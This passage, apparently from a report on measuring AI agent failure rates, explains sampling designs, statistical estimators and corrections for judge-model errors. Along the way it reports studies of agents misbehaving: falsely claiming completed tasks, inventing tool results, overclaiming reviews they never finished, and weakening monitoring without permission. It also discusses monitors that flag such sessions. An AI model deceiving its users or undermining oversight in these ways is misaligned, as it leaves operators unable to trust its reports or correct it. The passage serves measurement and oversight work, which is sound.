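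Even the retailer's own multiplier is imprecise, because it is based on only 10 reports. Allowing for chance, it could be anywhere from about 11 to about 40, which would put the second retailer's estimate between 550 and 2,000 failures.

The much bigger danger is that people in the second setting report a different share of failures. If the 50 reports came from programmers, who might report half of all failures, there would have been only 100 failures. If they came from patients whose insurance claims an agent had mishandled, perhaps one failure in 200 would lead to a report, and there would have been 10,000. If nobody reports a certain kind of failure, the estimate for that kind is zero whatever the multiplier.

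Mengesha and colleagues give a real example in an appendix on deepfake investment scams. In 2024, the FBI received about 42,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency scam that it associates with AI-generated media. Surveys from 2005 to 2017 found that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. That rate implies a multiplier of about 20, and so about 850,000 victims.

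The 4.8% may not apply to this scam. The 42,000 complaints involved losses of $5.8 billion, or about $138,000 each, and someone who loses that much is presumably much more likely to complain than someone who buys a fake diet pill. If a quarter of victims complained, there would have been about 170,000 of them, a fifth of the estimate. On the other hand, the surveys counted complaints to many organisations, so the share of victims who complained to the FBI may be lower. Mengesha and colleagues consider the evidence weak and decline to say whether these scams are becoming more or less harmful relative to exposure.

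For agents, no public source seems to provide both numbers needed for the calculation, a count of failures and how many of them were reported. Anthropic's searches of its own cybersecurity transcripts come close to a full review, but the transcripts came from tests, which had no ordinary users to report failures. Tang and colleagues counted developers' objections to what coding agents had done, but not how many of these the developers reported publicly. Even if they had, the multiplier would apply to coding, where failures are easier to spot. Using it for customer service would probably give far too low an estimate.

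A multiplier can also become outdated. If July's news about escaped agents made users twice as likely to report odd behaviour, a multiplier from June would overstate July's failures by a factor of two. A firm that has reviewed every session is probably more careful than most, so its customers may also find it easier to report problems.

### What the data of 2026 can support

**Worst-case bounds** rank first. An analyst can calculate them for any survey with a known response rate, without assuming anything about nonrespondents. The bounds will usually be too wide to compare vendors or set insurance premiums, but they prevent the worse mistake of treating the share among volunteers as the share among all firms. If the range is still very wide under reasonable assumptions, giving no estimate is better than publishing the midpoint.

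The second correction is **reweighting**. Anthropic's data on tool calls give a rough idea of what agents do, at least on one developer's models. A developer or deployer that knows its failure rate for each kind of work could use similar figures to correct for its own mix of work. Outsiders mostly lack those rates, but they can still reweight comparisons within a catalogue, as Kumar and colleagues did, which can show that an apparent pattern comes from the mix of records.

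**Capture-recapture** comes third. Counting the overlaps between the existing databases could produce an estimate within weeks. With careful matching, the estimate would probably be a minimum for the number of incidents that could have become public, because shared news sources and famous cases increase the overlap, which lowers the estimate. It would not include the private failures that most need counting, and turning it into a rate would still require a measure of exposure.

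**Multipliers** are last because nobody has published one for agents, and those from other fields are too risky to borrow. New data could also improve them faster than any other correction. If one large retailer published a month of reviewed refund sessions alongside the number of complaints, other retailers with similar agents and customers could make a reasonable first estimate of their own failures from the complaints they already have.

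## How can one operator draw a sample of agent sessions that yields a failure rate?

A company that holds its own session logs can draw a *probability sample*, in which every session has a known, nonzero chance of being selected, and then check the selected sessions carefully, so it needs none of these corrections. A sample of a few thousand can give a useful estimate of how often a fairly common failure occurs across millions of sessions. Rare failures require much larger samples, so much of the sample design aims to get more information from each session that someone reads.

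### Listing the sessions

A retailer whose refund agent handles 10 million sessions in a quarter might want to know how often the agent pays the wrong person. It first has to choose a unit to count. The session is a natural choice because the money either reaches the right person or does not, however many tool calls that took. The retailer also needs a rule for what counts as one session. If a customer returns the next day to ask about the same refund, counting the two conversations as one session or two affects the rate.

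Next, the retailer needs a *sampling frame*, the list from which it will draw the sample. It can build the list from its session logs, but crashed sessions are especially likely to be missing, and a missing session can't be sampled. The retailer can look for gaps by comparing the list with the payment system's record of the agent's refunds. It should remove test runs but keep real sessions that have no usable transcript, because the payment records may still show what happened. It should also wait some weeks before drawing the sample, because customers discover some wrong payments only when they read their card statements.

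### Choosing which sessions to check

The simplest design is a *simple random sample*, which gives every session the same chance of selection. If the agent pays the wrong person in 0.07% of sessions, a sample of 5,000 will contain three or four failures on average, which is too few for a precise estimate.

The retailer can do better by dividing the sessions into strata, using information it has about all of them. For example, its software could flag a session if the refund went to a new card, the payment system returned an error or the customer later complained. The retailer then checks a larger share of the flagged sessions than of the unflagged ones, though every unflagged session must still have some chance of selection. A flagged session counts as a failure only if a reviewer judges it to be one. Reviewers should see flagged and unflagged sessions mixed together, with the flags hidden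 so that they don't influence the reviewers' judgments.

The retailer must also save each session's chance of selection, because without it nobody can correct for the deliberate imbalance. *Harness-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests agents on 300 tasks, selected 80 runs for close inspection from each combination of model and surrounding software, 20 with full marks and 60 without. Three quarters of the inspected runs therefore fell short of full marks, whatever the true share was. The benchmark's team kept the selection chances, so an analyst can weight the runs back to their true proportions.

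### Weighting the results

Suppose the retailer checks 500 of its 100,000 flagged sessions and 4,500 of its 9.9 million unflagged ones. Each flagged session in the sample then stands for 200 sessions, and each unflagged one for 2,200. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, published in 1952, turns this idea into a formula:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *πᵢ*)

The estimated failure rate is (1/*N*) Σ *yᵢ*/*πᵢ*, where *N* is the number of sessions in the frame and the sum runs over the sampled sessions. For each sampled session *i*, *yᵢ* is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise, and *πᵢ* is its chance of being sampled. Each session therefore has a weight of 1/*πᵢ*, which in this example is 200 for flagged sessions and 2,200 for unflagged ones. If reviewers find 25 failures among the flagged sessions and one among the unflagged, the estimated number of failures is 25 × 200 + 1 × 2,200 = 7,200,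 or 0.072% of 10 million. Without the weights, the failure rate would appear to be 26 in 5,000, or 0.52%, about seven times too high.

The *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator*, from 1943, is for samples drawn one session at a time, where a session goes back into the pool after each draw and can come up again:

estimated failure rate = (1/*N*) × (1/*m*) × Σ (*yᵢ* / *pᵢ*)

*m* is the number of draws and *pᵢ* is the chance that a single draw picks session *i*. If a tenth of the draws go to flagged sessions, each flagged session has a 0.1/100,000, or one in a million, chance of being picked on each draw. With 5,000 draws, each flagged failure counts as 1/(5,000 × 0.000001) = 200 failures, the same as before. The two estimators give nearly the same answer when the sample is a tiny part of the frame. Hansen–Hurwitz is more convenient when every session has its own selection chance, because the chance for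 a single draw is easy to calculate.

Both estimators are unbiased, meaning that each one's average over many possible samples equals the true rate. This holds even if the flags are useless, although bad flags make the estimates less precise.

### 5,000 checks for 10 million sessions

Suppose that 5% of the flagged sessions and 0.02% of the rest are failures. That makes 5,000 flagged failures and 1,980 unflagged ones, for a true failure rate of 0.07%. The retailer can check 5,000 sessions and has to decide how to divide them between the two groups.

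The *standard error* measures how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate. For a stratified sample, it is:

standard error = √ Σ [ *Wₕ*² × *rₕ*(1 − *rₕ*) / *nₕ* ]

The sum runs over the strata. *Wₕ* is a stratum's share of all sessions, *rₕ* is its failure rate, and *nₕ* is the number of its sessions that the retailer checks.

| Design | Flagged sessions checked | Unflagged sessions checked | Failures expected in the sample | Standard error (percentage points) |
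|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 50 | about 4,950 | 3.5 | 0.037 |
| Even split | 2,500 | 2,500 | 125.5 | 0.028 |
| Mostly unflagged | 500 | 4,500 | 25.9 | 0.023 |
| Almost all flagged | 4,900 | 100 | 245 | 0.14 |

The even split finds 36 times as many failures as the simple random sample but reduces the standard error by only a quarter. The third design finds far fewer failures than the even split but is more precise, and it is close to the best possible split of about 670 flagged and 4,330 unflagged sessions. The last design finds the most failures but gives by far the worst estimate.

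Unflagged failures are only 28% of all failures, but in the third design they account for 82% of the estimate's variance (the square of its standard error), because each one in the sample counts as 2,200. A sample will contain about one of them on average, and 41% of samples will contain none. If the retailer finds 25 flagged failures and no unflagged ones, it will estimate a rate of 0.05%. The usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors either way, would run from 0.031% to 0.069%, which misses the true rate. The interval is too narrow because the calculation treats the unflagged failure rate as exactly zero. A sample with so few failures needs a method designed for small counts.

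Better flags can reduce the standard error more than checking extra sessions. If new flags missed only a tenth as many failures, and the total number of failures stayed the same, the third design's standard error would fall to 0.013 points. With the old flags, the retailer would have to check about 15,600 sessions to match that standard error.

These formulas assume that the retailer draws sessions individually. Picking 50 shops and checking 100 sessions from each might be easier, but sessions from the same shop tend to succeed or fail together. This multiplies the variance by roughly 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*, where *b* is the number of sessions per shop and *ρ* is the correlation between sessions from the same shop. With a correlation of 0.05, the factor is about 6, and the 5,000 sessions give an estimate about as precise as 840 independent ones would.

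### Pinterest's daily sample

Pinterest has used a design like this every day for over a year to estimate the share of views that go to posts that break its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The company cannot rely on users' reports, because people often don't report harmful posts, especially ones they were looking for. The estimated share of views correlates only weakly with confirmed reports.

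Instead of two strata, Pinterest gives each post its own weight:

weight = views^*ν* × (score^*γ* + *ε*)

The score comes from the models Pinterest already uses to detect violations. The exponents *ν* and *γ* control how strongly views and the score affect selection, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The floor, *ε*, is a small positive number that keeps low-scoring posts eligible. A post with no score yet gets a typical one, such as the day's median. The chance of picking a post in a single draw is its weight divided by the total weight of all posts.

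If two posts have 1,000 views each and scores of 0.9 and 0.01, and the floor is 0.001, their sampling weights are 901 and 11. The first post is about 82 times as likely to be drawn, so when it is drawn it counts for about 1/82 as much in the estimate. A separate language model then labels the selected posts without using the score, and Pinterest applies a version of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator that also accounts for views.

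In three policy areas, the share of violating posts in the sample was 6.0, 11.4 and 10.8 times what sampling by views alone would have produced with the same number of labels. The company labels 10,000 to 100,000 posts a day in each area, which is typically enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% in the weekly average. It keeps the actual prevalence confidential, so outsiders can learn only from the design.

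Finding 6 to 11 times as many violations does not make the estimate 6 to 11 times as precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising *γ* from 0 to 1 increased the share of violations in the sample from 0.5% to 1.9% and narrowed the confidence interval by 46%. But raising it to 4 made the interval 2.9 times as wide as at 1. As in the retailer's fourth design, the sample had too few low-scoring items, and each one had too much weight in the estimate. In another simulation, making the score much less accurate widened the interval by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average.

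### From posts to agent sessions

An agent operator could copy most of this design, but sessions are harder to sample and label than posts. One label on a post covers all of its views, possibly millions, while each session happens only once. The weight therefore doesn't include views, and it depends only on the score and the floor unless the operator wants a rate per tool call or per dollar refunded.

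A session also takes longer to check. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that investigates faults on a cloud platform hundreds of times a day, taking several dozen steps each time. The paper reports that small language models run by the company itself can assess every session from a day at an acceptable cost. The team had no correct labels for the individual steps, so it does not report how accurate the assessments were. An operator could still use such assessments as scores for choosing which sessions people check.

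The refund agent's reviewers would need payment records as well as the transcript, whereas a reviewer can judge a post by looking at it. The retailer waits before drawing its sample, so the score can include later events such as complaints and reversed payments.

Operators can reduce the number of careful checks by having a cheap model label every sampled session and people check a random subset. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) tested this on about 5,000 real coding sessions in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*. When every session was carefully labeled, it took 3,045 sessions on average to show that the next session had less than a 10% chance of revealing a new kind of failure. With cheap labels and random checks, it took 896 careful labels but 8,943 sessions. The second method saves money if running the cheap model costs much less than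 a careful check.

Their method requires that every real failure have some chance of being checked carefully, for the same reason that Pinterest has a floor. They also describe a simple way to limit the weights. If a tenth of all draws are made at random from the whole population, no session can count for more than ten times what it would in a simple random sample.

An earlier model had scored each session, and the team running the experiment counted every session with a score of at least 70 as a success without checking it for failures. This is acceptable for comparing statistical methods, but an operator should avoid it because they would be using the model's score as the label.

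### When the sample contains no failures

If the retailer checks 5,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no failures, the failure rate could still be above zero. If each session has a chance *p* of failing, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* sessions is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*. With 5,000 sessions, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/5,000, or 0.06%.

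To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the retailer would have to check about 300,000 sessions and find no failures. At ten minutes per session, that is 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work for one person. If it found one failure, it would have to check about 474,000 sessions in total. Flags hardly reduce this work, because 99% of sessions are unflagged and the retailer would still have to check about 297,000 unflagged sessions to rule out a higher rate among them.

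Estimating a failure rate precisely takes even more data than putting an upper bound on it. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that it takes about 10 million samples to estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate.

The rule of three also assumes that the retailer chose the number of sessions in advance. If the retailer checks the results every day and stops as soon as they seem good enough, it is more likely to stop during a lucky run, and the 95% confidence level no longer applies. Li, Hays and colleagues designed their bound to remain valid no matter when a developer stops.

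### Making rare failures common

Researchers have found ways to estimate very low failure rates without hundreds of thousands of labels. Most of these methods use *importance sampling*, which applies the same weighting idea to a model's possible answers. The researcher samples from a source that produces failures more often, then gives each failure less weight.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a particular request. They create an unsafe version of the model by altering its internal activity, sample answers from that version, and calculate:

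estimated chance = (1/*k*) × Σ [ *t*(*xᵢ*) / *u*(*xᵢ*) × *h*(*xᵢ*) ]

Here *k* is the number of sampled answers. For each answer *xᵢ*, *t* is the chance that the original model would write it, *u* is the chance that the unsafe version would, and *h* is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model writes a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe version writes it once in 10. Each copy then counts as *t*/*u*, or 0.001, of a failure. Sampling the unsafe version 500 times would produce about 50 copies and an estimate of 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. The original model would probably not produce the answer even once in 500 attempts.

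This approach matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The experiments also show why repeated sampling matters. When Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model, answered 313 harmful requests once each, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. After 10,000 attempts at each request, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

Kim and colleagues searched for the inputs that cause failures. They wrote maths problems with interchangeable names and numbers, and found that a few values caused most of the errors. For one model, 82% of the failures on one type of problem involved the fraction 2/7. Concentrating on such values reduced the number of model runs needed for a given precision by a factor of up to 156, though most reductions were less than tenfold.

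Importance sampling can give a badly wrong failure rate if the altered model fails in different ways from the original. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, studied a model trained to write more secure code. On one task, the altered model produced none of the insecure programs that the original had written in direct tests, and two importance sampling estimates were more than 60 times too low. As in the retailer's case, the failures that the sampling method overlooks cause the largest errors.

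A method called ALE reverses the effect of a model's safety training and keeps changing the model in the same direction, beyond where it was before that training, until failures become common. It then measures how quickly the failure rate changes and extrapolates back to the safety-trained model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, ALE could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the rates found by direct counting. It needs the models' probabilities for each possible next word, which outsiders can usually get only for open-weight models.

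All three methods give a failure rate for inputs that the researchers chose. Suppose a model fails one time in 10 on request A and one time in 100,000 on everything else. The overall failure rate is 0.011% if A makes up one in 1,000 requests, but 0.0011% if it makes up one in 100,000. Testing on request A can't show which rate is right, because that depends on how often users send it. Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. They therefore call an estimate for a single request a poor proxy for behaviour in deployment.

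Agents add further difficulties. An operator can't run a deliberately unsafe agent on real customers' accounts, so it would need a realistic simulation of the agent's tools. The ratios in the formula also multiply over a long session, so a few sessions could end up with nearly all of the weight.

Finding failures and measuring their rate can also require different samples. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, gave a model 5,694 prompts five times each, then 150 times each. The number of prompts that produced at least one unsafe answer rose from 771 to 1,554, but the overall share of unsafe answers barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. An operator that wants a failure rate is therefore usually better off checking more sessions than rerunning the same ones, though reruns may be more useful to an engineer looking for hidden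 weaknesses.

### Rates that developers have published

OpenAI has published the most detailed failure rates from sampled real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, including about 700,000 with GPT-5.4. They sampled users' messages at random, with an equal chance for each eligible message, and a language model labelled the reply. Among the rates for GPT-5.4 were:

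| Behaviour | Replies per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Presenting information as true despite reasoning that it was not | 322 |
| Claiming to have completed a task without doing so | 259 |
| Misstating or inventing a tool's results | 207 |
| Using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to search | 35 |
| Claiming to be working in the background | 8 |

These rates have a clear unit, period and population, which makes them far more useful than a count of incidents. But the sampling frame excludes much of the work that people give to agents. It leaves out business accounts, API traffic and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as well as temporary chats, conversations with attachments and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models.

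OpenAI collected the rates to test a forecasting method. Before releasing a model, it takes real conversations with the previous model, has the new one write the next reply, and counts the failures. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4, for the calculator behaviour, was 21 times too low. Across all 20 behaviours, the forecasts were on average no more accurate than assuming that the previous model's rates would stay the same, although they did better on most of the behaviours whose rates changed substantially. An operator with a good measurement of last month's failure rate may therefore have a reasonable forecast for this month's.

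The team also searched the 700,000 conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They concluded that no such behaviour occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. That limit, about 20/*n*, is much looser than the rule of three because they assumed their search would reliably notice a new behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and because they allowed for up to ten new behaviours at once. They suggest stratified sampling for rarer failures as future work.

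OpenAI also sampled about 120,000 coding sessions by its own staff, but used them to test whether it could simulate an agent's tools realistically. It drew them only from sessions for which it had a full copy of the code, so even a random sample of them does not represent all staff sessions.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* gives rates per agent session, based on a language-model review of 8,600 transcripts from a public dataset of coding sessions and from its authors' own agents. In the public dataset, the agent seriously oversold its success in 1.8% of sessions and seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9%. The dataset contains sessions that developers had made public, so these are not rates for coding agents in general.

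The 1.8% is a share of sessions, while OpenAI's 0.26% is the share of replies that falsely claimed a completed task. If each session had seven replies, each with an independent 0.26% chance of a false claim, about 1.8% of sessions would contain at least one. The two studies also define the behaviour differently, so comparing the figures doesn't show which agents are more honest.

OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate alerts in tens of millions of sessions, and it could become the first stage of a proper sample. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but this does not show whether it catches failures that employees did not notice. OpenAI could estimate how many failures the monitor misses by checking a random sample of the sessions without alerts. If it checked 3,000 and found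 no failures, the rule of three would put the failure rate in those sessions below 0.1%, which in 20 million sessions could still mean up to 20,000 missed failures.

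## How do labelling errors and unnoticed failures distort a measured rate?

A representative sample gives an accurate failure rate only if the company labels the sampled sessions correctly. Careful human checks are expensive, so companies often use a *judge model*, a language model that reads each transcript and labels the session as a failure or not. When failures are rare, even a very accurate judge can make the measured rate twice the true rate. Judges also miss failures that leave no trace in the transcript.

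### When half of the detected failures are false

Suppose a refund agent fails in 0.1% of a million sessions, which is 1,000 failures. The judge finds all of them, but it also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 999,000 successful sessions. That adds 999 false alarms, so about half of the flagged sessions were successful, and the measured failure rate is about 0.2%.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Its *recall*, *r*, is the share of real failures that it flags, and its *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of successful sessions that it flags. Together they determine the measured rate:

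measured rate = *r* × true rate + *f* × (1 − true rate)

Missed failures lower the measured rate in proportion to the share missed. A judge that misses half of all failures and raises no false alarms halves the measured rate, whether the true rate is 0.1% or 20%. False alarms can multiply a low rate many times over, because they come from successful sessions, which far outnumber the failures. With a false-positive rate of 1%, a judge that catches every failure would measure a true rate of 0.1% as about 1.1%. The table shows the effect of a judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

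| True rate | Measured rate | Share of detected failures that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 85% |
| 1% | 1.4% | 35% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 10% |
| 20% | 18.4% | 2% |

False alarms and missed violations cancel out at a true rate of about 4.8%. Most violations that Pinterest measures are much rarer than that, so Dobi and colleagues tune the judge's instructions to minimise false alarms while keeping recall acceptable.

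### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Medical screening tests have the same problem, and Walter Rogan and Betsy Gladen published a correction for them in 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judge models. Rearranging the formula above gives:

measured rate = *f* + true rate × (*r* − *f*)

true rate = (measured rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

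If a judge with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.5% flags 1.2% of sessions, the corrected failure rate is (1.2 − 0.5) / (90 − 0.5), or about 0.8%. In 100,000 sessions, the judge would flag 1,200, of which about 496 would be false alarms. The other 704 would be 90% of the real failures, so there would be about 782 real failures.

The formula can also give a negative answer. If the same judge flags only 0.3% of sessions, the corrected rate is −0.2%, because the judge has flagged fewer sessions than its false alarms alone should have produced. Either this happened by chance, or the company has overestimated the judge's false-positive rate for these sessions. Analysts usually replace a negative answer with zero, but the agent may still fail at a rate too low for this judge to measure.

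In a 2020 antibody survey in Santa Clara County, California, 50 of 3,330 people (1.5%) tested positive for Covid-19 antibodies, and the test's false-positive rate appeared to be about 0.5%. According to *Estimation of Covid-19 Prevalence from Serology Tests* (2020), the survey's team put the true share at 0.7% to 1.8%, while other researchers got 0.3% to 2.1%. Both ranges depend on the false-positive rate being close to 0.5%, because at a rate of 1.5% all 50 positives could have been false.

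Measuring a small false-positive rate takes a lot of checking. If the company estimates the corrected rate from *n* judged sessions, and the judge's errors from *a* known successes and *b* known failures, the standard error is approximately:

standard error = √ [ *m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *f*(1 − *f*)/*a* + *t*² × *r*(1 − *r*)/*b* ] / (*r* − *f*)

Here *m* is the measured rate and *t* is the corrected one. With 100,000 judged sessions, 1,000 known successes and 100 known failures, the standard error of the 0.8% estimate is 0.25 percentage points, and 97% of the variance comes from uncertainty about the false-alarm rate. Using 20,000 known successes instead of 1,000 would reduce the standard error to 0.07 points.

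Dividing by *r* − *f* also makes the correction unstable when the judge is weak. If recall is 30% and the false-positive rate is 20%, a one-point error in the measured rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. If recall equals the false-positive rate, the judge is no better than guessing and the formula divides by zero.

### Why borrowed error rates don't work

A judge's error rates depend on what it is judging. Suppose the false-positive rate is 0.2% for routine refunds, which make up 90% of sessions, and 3.2% for complicated ones, which make up the other 10%. The average is 0.5%, and the corrected rate is 0.8% as before. A company that tested its judge only on routine refunds would use 0.2% and get a corrected rate of 1.1%. If half of its test cases were complicated, the company would use 1.7% and get a negative rate.

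Dobi and colleagues argue that a conveniently chosen set of test posts would give the wrong average error rate at Pinterest, because high-risk posts may be harder to label. They therefore draw the posts for human checking at random from the daily sample and weight them in the same way as the rest. An agent operator should do the same with its sessions.

The judge's error rates can also change when the operator changes its agent. Lee and colleagues show that the operator can reuse the old rates if the judge's errors depend only on whether the answer was right. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this assumption by having judges mark two models' answers to biology questions. For one judge, *r* − *f* was 0.38 with one model's answers and only 0.09 with the other's. In one comparison, applying the same error rates to both models gave a confident result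 in favour of the wrong one. The assumption seems especially doubtful for agents, because some write much more convincing reports of success than others.

### How well do judges label agent sessions?

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested six judging methods with five models on 931 phone-agent sessions. The judges agreed with the final human labels in 76% to 91% of sessions, while pairs of human reviewers agreed in 88%. High agreement doesn't guarantee that a judge catches failures, because a judge that called every session a success would be 99% accurate if 1% of sessions failed. In the study, one model tended to reject successful sessions and another to accept failed ones, so changing the judge could raise or lower a measured failure rate.

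Two other studies report both kinds of error. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compares Microsoft's Universal Verifier with the judge from an older benchmark, WebVoyager. *VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a judge that reads a recording of the session with the VeriCUA system, which also inspects the files and databases the agent left behind.

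| Judge | Study | Failures missed | Successes wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | Rosset and colleagues, 106 web sessions | 60% | 12% |
| Universal Verifier | Rosset and colleagues, same sessions | 8% | 31% |
| Recording only | Sun and colleagues, Android tasks | 15% | 30% |
| VeriCUA | Sun and colleagues, same tasks | 8% | 12% |

(VeriCUA's last figure includes successes on which it declined to give a verdict.)

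The Universal Verifier is much better than WebVoyager's judge for its intended uses, benchmarks and training, where passing a failed session can reward an agent for failing. But if 1% of sessions really failed, the Universal Verifier would report a failure rate of about 32% at these error rates, compared with 12% for WebVoyager's judge. Routine refunds are probably easier to judge than these test tasks, but an operator would still need a judge with far fewer false alarms.

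Language-model judges do particularly badly at detecting unintended side effects, such as a purchase nobody asked for. In *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026), they scored 27% to 34% on a combined measure of precision and recall. These figures are rough because only 19 of the 292 sessions had side effects.

False claims of success are also hard to catch. Advani used five models to judge a mixture of real and false successes from simulated customer service. The best set-up rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, where guessing would score 50%. The judges tended to accept confident closing messages. When each method could flag 10% of sessions, the best judge caught 13% of the false successes, while a simple classifier trained on word patterns caught 72%. But half of the classifier's flags were wrong, and it did worse on kinds of work that were not in its training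 data.

Most of these judges are older than the best models available in December 2026, which may do better.

### What the transcript leaves out

Even a perfect reader can miss a failure if the evidence isn't in the material they read. When the refund agent refunded a kettle instead of a coffee machine, only the warehouse records could show the mistake.

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents whose tools had failed asserted a value they did not have, or invented a reason for withholding one, in 10% to 25% of cases, depending on the prompt. This happened almost entirely when the tool's response did not indicate a failure. Someone reading the transcript would see the same uninformative response that the agent saw.

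An agent may also skip part of its work. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs had misleading reports, which either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. A judge could catch this by comparing the files the agent opened with those it was supposed to read, but not from the final report alone.

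Other failures take weeks to appear. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) followed 4,505 agent-written code changes that popular open-source projects had accepted. Within 30 days, 4.5% had needed a fix that the team's judge or human reviewers confirmed. About half of those first fixes came in the first week, so a seven-day study would have reported a rate of about 2%. Some bugs take longer than 30 days to find, and *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) used a 90-day window for a similar study. Neither study would count a bug that nobody noticed, so a failure rate based on later fixes is likely to be too low.

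### Checking a small part against reality

*Two-phase sampling* can correct for the judge's errors and for many of the failures that don't show up in transcripts. The judge labels a large random sample of sessions. The company then checks a random part of the flagged sessions and a random part of the unflagged ones against the payment and warehouse records, and averages the two failure rates, weighting each by its group's share of all sessions.

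Suppose the judge again flags 1.2% of 100,000 sessions. The retailer checks 400 flagged sessions and finds 235 real failures, then checks 2,000 unflagged sessions and finds 20. The estimated failure rate is 1.2% × 235/400 + 98.8% × 20/2,000, or about 1.7%. That is more than twice the 0.8% from the Rogan–Gladen correction.

The earlier figure was too low because the judge's 90% recall covered only the failures visible to people who had read only transcripts. The judge caught 42% of all failures, and with that recall the Rogan–Gladen formula also gives 1.7%.

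The standard error of the two-phase estimate is about 0.22 percentage points, compared with about 0.26 if the retailer had skipped the judge and checked 2,400 sessions at random. The outcome checks correct the estimate, and the judge saves little work here because most of the failures are among the sessions it did not flag.

If the company selects sessions for checking without regard to the judge's labels, it can use a method called PPI++, which Fiedler describes:

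estimated rate = failure rate among checked sessions + λ × (share flagged in the whole sample − share flagged among checked sessions)

Suppose 1.8% of the checked sessions failed, and the judge flagged 1.5% of the checked sessions but 1.2% of the whole sample. The checked sessions were probably slightly worse than average, so the formula lowers the estimate. With λ at 0.6, roughly the best value for this judge, the estimate is 1.8% + 0.6 × (1.2% − 1.5%), or 1.6%. For a useless judge, λ would be close to zero and the estimate would depend almost entirely on the checked sessions, which makes PPI++ safer than Rogan–Gladen when the judge is weak.

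Outcome checks can be wrong too. In *SCALECUA* (2026), programs that checked agents' results agreed with expert reviewers in 82.5% of 160 sessions. OpenAI warns that software tests written for one solution can reject other valid ones. People should therefore review some of the outcome checks, including ones that found no failure.

### A strict rate and a loose rate

Some disagreements between reviewers are about what counts as a failure. Rosset and colleagues had the Universal Verifier score the same 597 sessions of a GPT-5 web agent by two criteria. The failure rate was 36.5% when judged by whether the agent acted well and 60.1% when judged by whether the user got what they wanted. An agent that a website blocked through no fault of its own could pass by the first criterion and fail by the second. Switching from the first to the second raised the failure rate by about two thirds, more than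 reweighting did in the earlier example of 1,000 sessions.

It can also be unclear whether an agent's code change has failed. METR (2026) asked the maintainers of three projects to review changes that agents had written and that had passed automated tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of human-written changes that the projects had adopted, but even after METR adjusted for this inconsistency, they would have rejected roughly half of the agents' changes. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that 22.9% of agents' changes were followed by a possible fix, five times the share followed by a confirmed fix.

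An agent can also reach the right result in the wrong way, for example by skipping a required identity check. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) calls this "corrupt success". According to Advani, the paper found such violations in 27% to 78% of the sessions that a customer-service benchmark counted as successes.

Studies also need a rule for counting ambiguous cases. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) reports agreement of 0.84 to 0.92 between a judge and human reviewers, on a scale where 1 is perfect. But it counted every case the humans found ambiguous as agreement, which raises the reported figure.

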